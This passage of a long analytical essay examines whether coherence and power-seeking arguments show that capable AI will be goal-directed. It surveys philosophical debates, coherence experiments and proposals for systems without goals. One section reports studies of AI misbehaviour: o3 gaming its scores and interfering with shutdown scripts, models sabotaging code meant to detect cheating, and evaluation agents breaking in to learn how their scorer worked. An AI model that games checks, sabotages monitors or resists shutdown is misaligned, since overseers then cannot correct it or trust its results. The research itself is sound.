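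The robot's choice between the cupboard and the rooms is a case of permuted inclusion, because the cupboard isn't one of the rooms. The robot had a 3/4 probability of choosing the rooms, but Tarsney has an example in which extra options make no difference. Going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down lets the agent choose between two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. An agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2, and down if it prefers outcome 2. The two preferences are equally likely, and the extra lottery attracts only agents that would have gone down anyway.

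Gallow worries about results of this kind because some definitions of power make it trivially useful. Tarsney replies that even his simpler results have consequences for behaviour. For example, an agent that can gain power in the sense of interiority will accept some risk of a bad outcome to get it, if the risk is small enough.

The two philosophers also differ on survival. Tarsney suggests that an agent that stays alive and does nothing could often bring about the same lottery as a dead agent. If so, an agent that survives can bring about any lottery that it could by dying, and usually more. He admits that this is an idealisation, and it matters a lot. If engineers would respond to the robot's shutdown by building a better robot, staying on and doing nothing wouldn't have that result, so survival would rule out an outcome that some agents want.

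Tarsney accepts that most real choices involve giving up some possibilities to gain others, so his first two senses rarely apply exactly. He expects power to be a better guide to behaviour when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. He also assumes that agents maximise expected utility, though he is sceptical of the argument that exploitation or selection would make them do so.

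### Whether training picks goals at random

The most important objection is that nobody builds an AI system by shuffling rewards. Thorstad illustrates this with a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two values gives a person who wants to rob her, but it isn't plausible that Thorstad could easily have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder as options creates many more ways to arrange the values so that they favour a crime, without making him much more likely to commit one. He thinks the same applies to an AI system that can learn values and has been trained reasonably well, though imperfectly.

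His second example, Dreamland, challenges the method of counting final states. It replaces the robot's cupboard with ten connected states in which the robot only counts sheep. The robot can move between these states but never leave them. Ten of the thirteen final states are now on the left, so with independent random rewards the robot goes left with probability 10/13, or about 77 per cent. If adding states like this would work on a real system, the danger is easy to remove. But it might fail because a capable system would treat the ten states as much the same, in which case counting states is a poor guide to what the system will do.

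The second possibility seems much more likely, and it is a serious problem for the argument. A defender could reply that the three rooms differ in ways that matter to many goals, while the ten states of Dreamland don't. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on knowing which goals are plausible, which means no longer counting all the arrangements equally.

Thorstad adds that avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering humanity. An agent with more power in Turner's sense is better able to achieve its goal, which might be to save the whales. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne likewise accept that an AI system may want power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity.

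Turner and his co-authors anticipated part of the objection. They acknowledged that some arrangements may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but answered that it may still be hard to specify one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. Turner later compared the problem to Minesweeper. In this analogy, his theorems showed roughly that at least half the squares hide mines. That is useful to know, but a player who knows that all the mines are on the right can click on the left.

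In 2023 he added a note to his earlier post about the theorems, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He thought it gave a very unrealistic picture of what reward does in training. In his view, reward shapes the system that training produces, but the system need not aim at reward. He recommended the work on retargetability as more realistic. "Typical reward function" is therefore ambiguous. It could mean the function that engineers write down or the goal that the system learns. These may differ, and the learned goal is what matters for the system's behaviour.

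*The Veto Variable* (2026) emphasises that the original theorem, under symmetry assumptions, covers most reward functions but not all. It also leaves open the empirical question of whether the most advanced trained systems internally represent shutdown as a cost.

Training could also make power-seeking more common than the counts suggest. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that seeking power often produces useful results, which trainers then reward. If trainers punish the power-seeking they notice, they may teach the system to seek power discreetly. The paper also cites an experiment in which language models fine-tuned to maximise reward in a game took the most power-seeking actions. Thorstad is right that the count of reward functions doesn't give a probability for trained systems, but his objection doesn't show that the true probability is lower.

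Whether a system becomes more likely to avoid shutdown as the number of alternatives grows depends on what training teaches it to value. Suppose training makes shutdown 27 times as likely as any one room to be the robot's favourite option. With three rooms, the robot prefers shutdown with probability 27/30, or 90 per cent. With 3,000 rooms, that falls to 27/3,027, or less than 1 per cent. But if training teaches the robot to value shutdown above every room, as Thorstad learned to value helping people above every crime, adding rooms doesn't make it more likely to avoid shutdown.

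## If the reward function is simple

Counting reward functions gives every arrangement of rewards the same weight, including arrangements too irregular for anyone to write down. The third premise we could add is that the reward function is simple, which excludes these arrangements. The argument for this premise is that real machines have limited size, so whatever produces their behaviour must have a fairly short description, and that simple utility functions tend to produce goal-directed behaviour.

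### A table too large to build

David Krueger objected that one of Shah's examples, the agent with a random fixed policy, is probably physically impossible to build. Its policy has no pattern, so the agent would need a look-up table with a separate entry for each history, and Krueger thought this table would be larger than the universe.

Suppose a system makes ten choices between two actions, and observes a 0 or a 1 before each choice. There are 2 possible sequences of observations before the first choice, 4 before the second, and 1,024 before the tenth. The table therefore has 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 entries, and each takes one bit. The system's own earlier actions need no extra entries, because the table already determines them. In general, n choices take 2^(n + 1) − 2 bits, so each extra choice roughly doubles the table's size. A table for 265 choices takes more than 10^80 bits, about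 the number of atoms in the observable universe.

A cleverer encoding would hardly shorten most of the possible tables. There are 2^2046 of them, but fewer than 2^2036 descriptions that are more than ten bits shorter than the full list, so fewer than one table in a thousand has such a description.

Krueger concluded that the systems people build are far from this extreme. He also thought it would be hard to build agents that aren't coherent in a more intuitive sense, which he described as closer to caring about states. An agent that is coherent in this sense treats many histories as equivalent. For example, if the system remembers only how many 1s it has seen, it distinguishes 2 cases before the first choice, 3 before the second and 11 before the tenth, so its table has only 65 entries.

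But that saving comes from what the system remembers rather than from any goal it has. If someone filled in the 65 entries by tossing a coin, the system would still respond to a summary of the world, but with no recognisable goal.

### Short policies without goals

Shah replied to Krueger with the example of the twitching robot. Its program stays short however long it runs, even if the robot twitches at random. A limit on size therefore excludes the random fixed policy but not the robot.

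Requiring the reward function to be simple doesn't even exclude behaviour that looks random. A program can store a secret 256-bit number and use a standard scrambling function to turn that number and the history so far into an action. Such programs can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible policies, but no practical test could distinguish their choices from those in a random table.

Krueger also used an analogy, which he remembered as Yudkowsky's, of an agent that seems to understand mathematics except that it thinks 2 + 2 = 5. It is hard to build an agent with just that one mistake, and Krueger thought agents that lack goals might also be hard to build. Shah expected an AI system's beliefs to be consistent wherever the corresponding human beliefs are, but he thought this consistency was quite different from having a goal.

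Krueger wanted to claim that real, general intelligence *requires* goal-directed behaviour, given the physical limits on machines. He suspected that his real disagreement with Shah was about how far a system can depart from goal-directedness before its performance suffers. Shah accepted the broader point to the extent that it was about economic efficiency, and therefore about what people will find worth building.

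### A simple utility function inside the system

Shah's concession that explicit maximisers will usually pursue goals is a better basis for the premise, because a designer has to fit the utility function into the machine. In the ten-choice example there are 4^10 = 1,048,576 complete histories of observations and actions, and the number quadruples with each further step. The designer can't choose a separate utility for each history, so the function has to be a rule, such as "count the dollars at the end".

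Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* similarly considers only utility functions that are "computable and tractable". Its examples are a superintelligent system that makes paperclips and one that makes diamonds. Their policies differ, but both are expected to involve moving matter and energy efficiently.

However, a function that rewards twitching is also easy to compute, and how a system with such a function behaves depends on how it plans. Suppose an explicit maximiser has the utility function "total number of twitches, ever" and plans as far ahead as it can. It has a reason to prevent breakdowns and secure a supply of electricity. A second system assigns 1 to a twitch and 0 to anything else, and considers only its present action. It twitches and ignores everything else. Both functions are simple, but only the first system pursues a goal. Shah's concession therefore depends on the planning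 as well as the function, but it is still plausible, because anyone who goes to the trouble of building an explicit maximiser probably wants it to plan ahead.

### Which description has to be short

Nobody writes a utility function into a large neural network, so for these systems the premise has to be about how complex their behaviour is. In *Goals and short descriptions*, Michele Campolo (2020) suggests that stating a system's goal is a short way to describe its policies across many environments.

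If a system has four possible moves in each square of a maze, listing its moves takes two bits per square, or 200 bits for a 10 by 10 maze and 20,000 bits for a 100 by 100 maze. If a system instead learns from a small penalty on every square and a reward of 1 at the exit, the reward function only has to distinguish the exit from other squares. Given a map, the same short rule works in a maze of any size. A reward function with a different value for every square, and no pattern to the values, would be about as long as the list of moves. Campolo therefore compares the complexity of the reward function with the size of the environment.

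This also suggests why simple goals can be dangerous. If a few bits determine everything a system does, a small mistake in those bits can change its behaviour completely. As a compromise, Campolo suggests a system that has a goal but also follows explicit instructions in situations where the goal would lead to bad behaviour.

One reader objected that "always choose action A" is extremely simple but isn't goal-directed. Campolo agreed, mainly because such an agent does nothing to make sure it can keep choosing A if something goes wrong. Another suggestion was that the agent's goal is too *local*, since it concerns only the agent's own output. Campolo found that distinction useful. Under both explanations, goal-directedness requires more than simplicity.

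Another reader asked what exactly Campolo was measuring, and imagined a chess program like DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learns by playing against itself. The rule that recognises checkmate takes 100 bytes, the training code takes 50,000, and the finished network takes a billion. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so the finished network is no more complex than the training code, which could recreate it if run for long enough. The reader had been thinking of the algorithm the program runs while it plays.

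The billion bytes matter to Krueger's argument because it is about what fits inside a machine. In the example above, a billion bytes is enough for a completely arbitrary table covering 31 choices, so the limit is loose for short tasks. Time limits can also favour large policies over simple ones. As the reader pointed out, a program that searches for the best move tends to be simpler than a network that goes straight from the position to a move, but slower to run.

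The twitching robot counts as goal-directed if we measure only how simple its policy is. Measuring only the simplicity of the utility function makes every system count, because every policy maximises a function that gives 0 to every history, and no function is simpler. A more informative test compares a utility function that distinguishes the system's behaviour from other behaviour with a list of that behaviour that involves no planning.

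| System | Utility function that picks out its behaviour | Behaviour without planning |
|---|---|---|
| Random policy over ten choices | About 2,046 bits | About 2,046 bits |
| Twitching robot | Very short | Very short |
| Solver for a maze of 100 by 100 squares, with one route to the exit from each square | Very short | About 20,000 bits |

Only the maze solver has a utility function much shorter than the list. But the comparison has to limit computing time, because otherwise the list can be compressed into a short program that contains a planner. Orseau and colleagues met this difficulty when they compared agents with devices.

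### Policies that are optimal for random rewards

Vanessa Kosoy has proposed measures of agency that combine how well a policy serves some utility function with a measure of simplicity, but they seem impossible to compute. In *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* (2024), Dylan Xu, Richard Ngo and Martín Soto looked for a measure they could estimate. Their measure, which they call "coherence", is the probability of getting a policy by picking a random reward function and then a policy that is optimal for it, divided by the probability of getting the same policy by picking one at random. It isn't a test of the axioms of expected utility theory.

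For example, suppose a system can be in room A or room B, and at each step it can stay or switch. Each of the four possible moves has a reward drawn independently from the same uniform distribution, and the system gives rewards in the distant future almost as much weight as immediate ones.

| Policy | Probability through a random reward function | Probability if picked directly | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
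| Go to A and stay there | 17/48 | 1/4 | 1.42 |
| Go to B and stay there | 17/48 | 1/4 | 1.42 |
| Keep switching | 7/24 | 1/4 | 1.17 |
| Stay in whichever room it starts in | Almost 0 | 1/4 | Almost 0 |

The last policy is optimal only if staying in A is almost exactly as good as staying in B. A robot that twitches on the spot and never changes rooms follows this policy, so it scores close to zero even though its program is very short. In this respect the ratio is better than a measure of simplicity alone.

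John Wentworth proposed a stricter test that counts only later rewards, as in his theorem with Lorell about final states. Under this test, constant switching fails too.

Xu, Ngo and Soto generated 10,000 small worlds, each with ten states and four actions. Every action had a deterministic result, and in every state at least one action left the state unchanged. In half the worlds they found an optimal policy for a random reward function, and in the other half they picked a policy at random. To favour simpler reward functions, they gave rewards to a random selection of the possible moves, on average about half, and zero to the rest. They then trained a classifier to predict how each policy was produced without access to the rewards. If the classifier gives a probability P that a policy came from a reward function, the estimated ratio is P/(1 − P), so a probability of 0.8 gives a ratio of 4.

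The most useful clue was whether the policy stayed in one state forever. Policies that did were less likely to have come from a reward function. The second was how many exits the visited states had, with more exits making a reward function more likely. The third was how long the policy took to start repeating itself. The researchers chose the first two clues partly because they seemed to fit the power-seeking theorems, but are only weakly confident in this match.

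The experiment is evidence that optimal policies can differ recognisably from random ones, but it gives much less support to the idea that *simple* reward functions are special. Xu, Ngo and Soto's classifier failed to distinguish policies optimal for these sparser rewards from policies optimal for rewards on every move. They suggest that such small worlds may not show the difference. The structure of the worlds also mattered. When each action led to random states with random probabilities, the optimal policies for different reward functions were spread roughly evenly over all possible policies, and making the rewards sparser didn't change this.

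A follow-up, *Measuring Coherence and Goal-Directedness in RL Policies* (2024), had more success in Taxi, a simple game in which a taxi must take a passenger to the right place. The researchers trained 50 policies with random rewards only in final states and 50 with random rewards for every move. Their classifiers could distinguish the two groups "with the right parameters and enough tries". The researchers also took policies that had learned the real game and altered 70 to 80 of their moves so that the taxi got stuck in loops. As expected, the classifiers rated the altered policies lower. But ratings also started to fall for policies trained on the real game for more than 10,000 rounds, so the classifiers may have been detecting something other than pursuit of a goal.

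Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried a similar comparison on Meta's language model LLaMA-2-7B. They fine-tuned copies of the model on mathematics problems, giving some copies feedback on one random token (a word or part of a word) in each text and others feedback on every token. A classifier that examined the models' internal activity could then rank models fine-tuned on a different set of problems by whether they had received feedback on one token, ten tokens or every token. Xu and Rivera call these results preliminary. The results probably don't concern goals at all, since feedback on one random token doesn't give a model a simpler goal than feedback on the whole text.

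### Separating goals from planning

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that an observer can't work out what a system wants by looking for the simplest combination of a goal and a way of planning that explains its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann were thinking of machines that learn what people want by watching them, but their main construction works for any policy of the kind they consider.

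They describe an agent by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The pair explains a policy π if p(R) = π. Any reward function can explain any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces π. For example, here are four explanations of a player who always guesses 1 in the Two Coins Game with fair coins:

- The player wants dollars and plans well.
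- The player wants to lose dollars, but always chooses whatever is worst for that aim.
- The player likes guessing 1 and thinks only about the present guess.
- The player wants nothing and follows the rule "guess 1".

Each explanation fits perfectly even if the observer knows what the player would do after every possible history, so watching the player for longer can't help the observer choose between them.

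Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Anyone with a planner and a reward function can calculate the policy in one short step, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. Adding a few lines of code to the policy produces either the third or the fourth explanation, so both are always close to the simplest possible. The second explanation reverses both the goal and the planner of the first, so those two are about equally complex, but a machine that used the second explanation to help the player would make sure the player lost money. These comparisons assume a programming language that can express the steps briefly.

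Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation people would consider reasonable is more complex than the third and fourth kinds. For a human, it would have to specify many biases in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part is a conjecture, but the proven part is already a problem for the premise, because an explanation in which the system has no goal is always among the simplest. A short description of a system's policy therefore can't establish that the system has a goal.

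The result doesn't make a system any safer, since all four explanations predict the same actions. It also doesn't affect Shah's concession, because the builders of an explicit maximiser know which part is the utility function and which is the planner. To tell the two apart in a trained network, an observer would need evidence from inside the network or beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions". People rely on such assumptions when they watch someone lose at chess and conclude that the person was trying to win.

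## If nothing was optimised against goal-directedness

Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that finding a short description of a system's behaviour can't establish that the system has a goal. The fourth added premise avoids this difficulty because it concerns how the system came about. Issawiki's *Coherence and goal-directed agency discussion*, a list of open questions from this debate, words it as the condition that the system "wasn't specifically optimized away from goal-directedness". The claim is that a capable system meeting this condition will be goal-directed.

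### A claim about defaults

The premise comes from Oliver Habryka's comment on Richard Ngo's post *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), which largely sides with Shah. Habryka offered it as his reading of Yudkowsky. He thought he could restate the arguments for it but didn't do so there, and suggested that Arbital might have more background.

The exception matters because Yudkowsky doesn't think goals are inevitable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works, had studied how to build *corrigible* systems, which let people correct them or switch them off. Another commenter, Wei Dai, pointed out that this research would make little sense if Yudkowsky thought every intelligent system had to be goal-directed.

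Shah answered by separating the claim that intelligence implies expected utility maximisation, which he considered true but without content, from the claim that expected utility maximisation leads to goals *by default*. Goals aren't mathematically required, so designers could avoid them by choosing the right utility function, and Shah saw MIRI's work on corrigibility as an attempt to do so. He objected mainly to the first claim, because people who believe it has content will reject any safety method that doesn't work through the utility function.

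Dai tried to give the first claim some content. A process such as training removes incoherent behaviour only when that behaviour causes something that counts as a loss for the process. Dai therefore proposed treating two histories as the same outcome if no such process is likely to distinguish between them. For example, no process that shapes AI systems distinguishes between a robot twitching left-right-right and right-left-right, so both sequences belong to the same outcome and no utility function can value the first more highly. The robot still maximises a function that gives every outcome the same value, so the proposal also has to exclude such functions. Ngo replied that if the argument relies on facts about which goals to expect, coherence adds little.

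It is also unclear what "optimised" means. Yudkowsky gave a 75 per cent probability that any agent powerful enough to affect humanity's survival will have been under strong, general optimisation pressure. Shah would have said at least 95 per cent, since nobody builds a powerful agent by accident. But Yudkowsky's example of a system that escapes this pressure runs known algorithms on enormous computing power, and Shah thought known algorithms, such as Dijkstra's algorithm for finding the shortest route, were already highly optimised.

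Habryka's premise can't apply to everything that people have optimised. People optimised Dijkstra's algorithm heavily for speed, and nobody optimised it against having goals, but it has none. The premise therefore needs to specify how general a system must be, or what people optimised it for.

### What would count against it

If nothing was optimised against goal-directedness, the burden of proof shifts to anyone who expects a capable system to lack goals. They must explain what prevented it from having them, whereas without this premise, anyone who expects the system to have goals must explain where they would come from.

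This is fair only if both sides agree beforehand on what counts as optimising against goals. Otherwise a defender could answer every counterexample by pointing to some feature of the design that must have removed the goals. One reasonable test is whether developers who cared only about performance would have taken the same step. Cullen and colleagues penalised agents for repeating the same game length, which such developers wouldn't have done, so the penalty counts as optimisation against a particular kind of goal. Training a language model to predict text doesn't count, because they would have done that anyway.

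A system would therefore be evidence against the premise if developers built it purely for performance, it was capable in many fields, and no goal predicted its behaviour in new situations well. GPT-3 comes fairly close. OpenAI trained it to predict text, it could attempt a wide range of tasks, and Shah doubted that it cared about anything. A defender of the premise can reply that GPT-3 was much less capable than the systems the premise is about.

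One commenter thought that a lobotomised human can have a normal IQ and still be only weakly goal-directed. This suggests that intelligence and goal-directedness can separate, but it is poor evidence about what happens by default, because the weak goal-directedness resulted from surgery. He expected the first general AI to be goal-directed if it was simple and built from first principles, but thought it was "anyone's guess" whether it would be if people cobbled it together from many shallow insights. He and Dai later agreed that narrow systems with no drive to stabilise their values could still destroy humanity.

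### What people choose to build

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah set aside the question of whether people will build goal-directed agents. In *Will humans build goal-directed agents?* (2019), he thinks they probably will by default, mainly because they can easily phrase what they want from AI as a goal.

The economic argument is that people have goals and will pay for systems that help achieve them. Shah points out that this only requires the person and the AI system *together* to pursue the goal. A manager might choose a task each morning and have the system plan only for that day. The system could be very useful without having a goal that lasts longer than a day, though Shah warns that powerful optimisation over one day could still be unsafe.

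This arrangement may not survive competition. One commenter on Shah's earlier essay feared that people would lose out to anything that planned further ahead and could offer them a bargain that looked good in the short term, such as giving them whatever they wanted until the year 2200 and taking everything afterwards. Planning further ahead may also make a system care more about outcomes. Another commenter, replying to Ngo, observed that the more distant an agent's goal is, the more its actions are only a means to that goal, and the less reason it has to prefer one path over another.

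A second economic argument is that a system pursuing a goal can find methods that people wouldn't have thought of. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, a champion Go player, surprised experts and proved strong. Shah thinks this is a good argument, since few other ways to exceed human performance are known. He does suggest alternatives, such as a system that reasons as people do but for much longer.

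Shah found the argument from reinforcement learning less convincing. Its mathematics describes an agent that maximises reward over time, but the agents of 2019 mostly repeated what had worked before and coped badly with new situations. Training also took place in short episodes. Training an AI chief executive this way would take far too long, because the system would have to run companies many times over. Shah expected such jobs to require another method, which might not produce goals.

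This is the most dated part of the essay. Language models already know a lot before reinforcement learning begins, so developers don't have to teach them each long task from scratch. Shah himself later came to think deep reinforcement learning would probably produce strongly goal-directed systems.

He also considers the evidence from intelligent animals, which are goal-directed. Humans alone are a sample of one. Octopuses make the sample somewhat larger because their nervous systems evolved separately from ours, but evolution produced all of these animals, and AI developers can use other methods.

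The last argument is that goals make a system predictable. Someone playing chess against Magnus Carlsen can't predict his moves but can predict that he will win. Shah thinks this is a strange reason to build a goal-directed system if the prediction is that it will cause a catastrophe.

### What training on outcomes produces

If developers do reward their systems for results, Yudkowsky's argument from training suggests that the systems will pursue outcomes, but it doesn't settle which ones. *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, an essay on minds organised around a single fixed goal, argues that sufficiently varied training removes every goal except the one it rewards. Some training environments will offer few resources or little chance of a good score. An agent can't know when it will face one, so it prepares best by gathering resources and pursuing the rewarded goal as hard as it can everywhere.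 Any other goal will eventually distract the agent and lower its score, and training will weaken that goal in proportion to the distraction.

This argument depends on training environments that separate the rewarded goal from everything similar. In experiments with Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels, researchers trained agents without that separation. In one game, agents learned to reach a coin that was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agents often ran skilfully to the end without collecting it. More varied training reduced the problem, as the essay would predict. But the part of the agent that chose moves and the part that estimated future reward had learned different stand-ins for the coin, so the agent had no single goal.

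Large language models show a similar mixture. METR (2025), in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, found that OpenAI's o3 exploited flaws in the scoring in about 30 per cent of its attempts at one set of research tasks, but in less than 1 per cent on a broader set. A likely reason is that the model could see how the scoring worked in the first set. When METR asked o3 afterwards whether its behaviour had matched what the user wanted, it answered no, so the behaviour is hard to explain as a misunderstanding. It seems more likely that training taught o3 to get high scores, at least when it can see a way to do so.

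*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, suggests that the score alone doesn't determine what a model learns. They gave a model information about ways to cheat and then trained it on real programming environments that it could exploit. Once it had learned to cheat, it also behaved badly in unrelated tests, and in 12 per cent of runs it tried to sabotage code meant to detect cheating. When they instead told a model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still learned to get high scores by cheating, but most of the other bad behaviour disappeared.

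Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris give a general account of this in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). On their account, training strengthens whatever patterns of thought lead to behaviour that scores well, and three kinds of system can do equally well in training:

- A system that wants a high score, or something closely tied to it.
- A system that wants something else and scores well so that it can keep its influence.
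- A system with a patchwork of drives that together happen to produce high-scoring behaviour.

Only the first two clearly have the kind of goal that the expected utility argument requires. Which kind developers get depends on which kind training produces most easily, and the scores are not enough to determine that.

Researchers can also mistake a system's confusion about its instructions for determination to reach a goal. Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported in 2025 that o3 interfered with a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs to continue its task. The number fell to 7 when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then found that the resistance disappeared in a similar set-up when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the task. A system that cared strongly about finishing the task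 would still have had the same reason to resist.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is harder to dismiss as confusion, because METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. This supports the prediction that systems trained for success will find their own ways to achieve it, including ways nobody asked for. It can't show whether the agents valued a good score for its own sake, or whether they would pursue anything once the evaluation was over. It also doesn't test Habryka's premise directly, which would require comparing these agents with equally capable ones trained differently.

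### Whether weak goals grow

The mixed evidence makes Filan's last question more important. If training produces only a patchwork of weak goals, the outcome depends on whether those goals strengthen over time. AI Impacts expects some pressure towards stronger goals, provided the system starts out at least minimally goal-directed.

An exchange in the comments on Ngo's post suggests how the pressure might work. Ngo had written that no coherence theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time. A commenter objected that an agent that foresees its goals changing could bargain with its future self to merge their utility functions, which would benefit both.

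Suppose an agent wants apples this year and knows it will want bananas next year. Its land suits bananas this year and apples next year. If it always plants what it wants at the time, it harvests two apples and then two bananas. If it plants what suits the land, it harvests ten of each. The second plan is better by both sets of preferences. But once the agent has stored the bananas, it will no longer want to plant apples, so it needs some way to commit itself in advance. A system that could rewrite its own goals could adopt a lasting utility function that gives weight to both fruits.

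The example supports Shah's view that drift is unlikely at low levels of intelligence and plausible at higher ones, because the agent must foresee the change and be able to do something about it. It also suggests that drift would make goals more stable but not necessarily narrower, since the merged function counts both fruits.

Biology provides some evidence against drift towards a single obsession. A commenter on Grace's essay noted that addiction and obsessive behaviour are forms of strong goal-directedness, yet they have not become dominant among intelligent animals. People usually pursue several goals without maximising any of them. But like the evidence from mammals' drives, this is weak evidence about systems that could rewrite their own motives.

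### Systems designed without goals

Some researchers think AI can be very capable without having goals of its own. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler describes *comprehensive AI services*, in which separate systems would translate, design circuits, prove theorems or write software, each with a limited task, time and budget. Some services would develop new ones, so together they could learn to do anything people wanted without any of them pursuing a long-term aim. Drexler thinks this resembles how engineers already work, and that people could get the benefits of superintelligence without building a single all-purpose agent.

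Ngo noticed that limits on time and resources are not preferences about world states. A translation service that finishes in a second and one that secretly takes over a data centre for a week might produce identical translations. A utility function can distinguish them only if it depends on the path as well as the result. Services are therefore a practical example of systems that might be representable as expected utility maximisers but have no goal for the future of the world.

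The main objection is that companies have a commercial reason to build agents. Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that a system that chooses its own actions will outperform one that only advises, partly because it can also choose which data to collect and which calculations to run. Companies now sell AI agents that carry out long programming tasks, which supports his prediction. But each of those tasks still has a limit, so this doesn't yet decisively refute Drexler.

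*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and others, proposes a system called Scientist AI. It would combine a world model that generates theories to explain the data with a component that uses those theories to answer questions. Both would attach a degree of uncertainty to their outputs. The system would be designed to understand the world rather than to act in it or please anyone. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that blocks another AI system's proposed action if it estimates that the action is too likely to cause harm. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit organisation, to develop the idea.

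Keeping goals out of such a system takes care, because predictions can affect what they predict. Suppose the system forecasts whether a bank will fail. If it announces a 99 per cent chance, customers panic and the bank fails with that probability; if it announces 5 per cent, they stay calm and the bank fails with that probability instead. Both forecasts are accurate. But if training penalises the squared error, the expected penalty is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for the first and 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for the second. Training on what happens would therefore favour the 99 per cent forecast, which makes the bank almost certain to fail.

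One solution is a *counterfactual oracle*, which predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. Its trainers grade it only when nobody has read the answer. Shah and Vanessa Kosoy discussed such oracles and *recursive amplification*, in which a system learns to imitate a person who has help from earlier versions of the system. Shah thought both methods could find actions with good long-term consequences without having to carry them out. He and Kosoy later argued over whether Google Maps, which isn't generally intelligent, is a relevant example of planning without goals.

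Kosoy expected these systems to be uncompetitive. Forecasting is hard for a system that has no information about which features of the future matter, and harder still if it must make no prediction when its confidence is low. For systems that learn to plan by emulating people, accurately emulating human thinking for long periods at high speed may take more capability than gaining a decisive advantage over humanity, so a goal-directed system could gain that advantage first. She also warned that a system nobody designed to have goals might acquire them, either through self-fulfilling predictions or because training had produced a component with a goal of its own.

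### Exceptions or counterexamples

In a later discussion, Shah proposed setting aside the term "goal-directed" and asking how far a system does four things: consider many plans, predict their consequences, rate them by some fairly simple measure, and carry out the one with the highest rating. A system that does all four will sometimes rate a plan highly *because* it disempowers people, if that improves the outcome by the system's measure. Google Maps does the first three within a narrow domain and leaves the fourth to the driver. Scientist AI would predict consequences, but its designers want to keep it from choosing plans and carrying them out in the world.

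Scientist AI is an exception that Habryka's premise allows, if optimising against goal-directedness means making choices that developers wouldn't make for performance alone. Its designers give up its ability to act, and may have to grade its forecasts in unusual ways, specifically to keep it from having goals. If it works, it will show that people can optimise a capable system away from goal-directedness, but not that such systems arise when nobody tries to make them.

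Drexler's services are a more serious challenge. A company might limit a translation service to one second because computing time is expensive, which isn't optimising against goal-directedness. If a collection of such services matched the best agents at long and varied work, the premise would be false, at least for the collection. If the services did worse than those agents and people kept them only for safety, they would be another exception.

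Google Maps and GPT-3 count against any version of the premise that covers every capable system. A narrower version is more plausible: developers who train a general system to succeed at long, open-ended tasks will get a goal-directed one unless they take steps to prevent it. But this version depends on what developers reward, so it doesn't support inferring goal-directedness from intelligence or expected utility maximisation alone.

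## Whether more capable models are more coherent

If pressure towards coherence grows with capability, larger and newer models should be more coherent than smaller and older ones. Researchers have tested this in several ways and reached apparently opposite answers, partly because they use "coherent" for at least four different properties.

| Property | A system that lacks it |
|---|---|
| Preferences that satisfy the axioms | Prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples |
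| Consistent errors | Gives a different wrong answer each time someone repeats a question |
| A single purpose | Resembles a company whose departments work against each other |
| Persistence | Loses track of a long task halfway through |

These properties can come apart. A stopped clock makes perfectly consistent errors, but it has no preferences and never finishes a task.

### Impressions of intelligence and coherence

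In 2023 the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the "hot mess" theory, that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be. He tested it by surveying people he knew. Four people listed AI models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and institutions, for a total of 60 entries. Five people then sorted the entries by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence.

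According to *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), he didn't tell the raters his hypothesis, shuffled the entries, and asked each rater about only one of the two qualities. The raters' answers fitted the theory. Among living creatures, AI models and organisations alike, the entries that one group considered more intelligent were the ones that the other group considered less coherent.

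The eleven raters were a small sample with similar scientific backgrounds. They mostly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence. That may be because the question combined three things: whether one fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour, whether its goals are consistent, and whether it avoids undermining itself. In the discussion under *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critique of the later paper, one commenter thought the first two parts explain why a thermostat, which has one simple aim, seems more coherent than Google. A more intelligent entity can skilfully pursue many unrelated aims.

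Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged that people may mistake intelligent creatures' behaviour for incoherent because it is harder to understand. He also suggested that effectiveness is roughly an entity's total capability multiplied by the fraction it uses coherently. If capability rises from 10 to 100 while the fraction falls from 0.8 to 0.4, effectiveness rises from 8 to 40. A less coherent system could therefore be more dangerous.

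### Consistent and inconsistent errors

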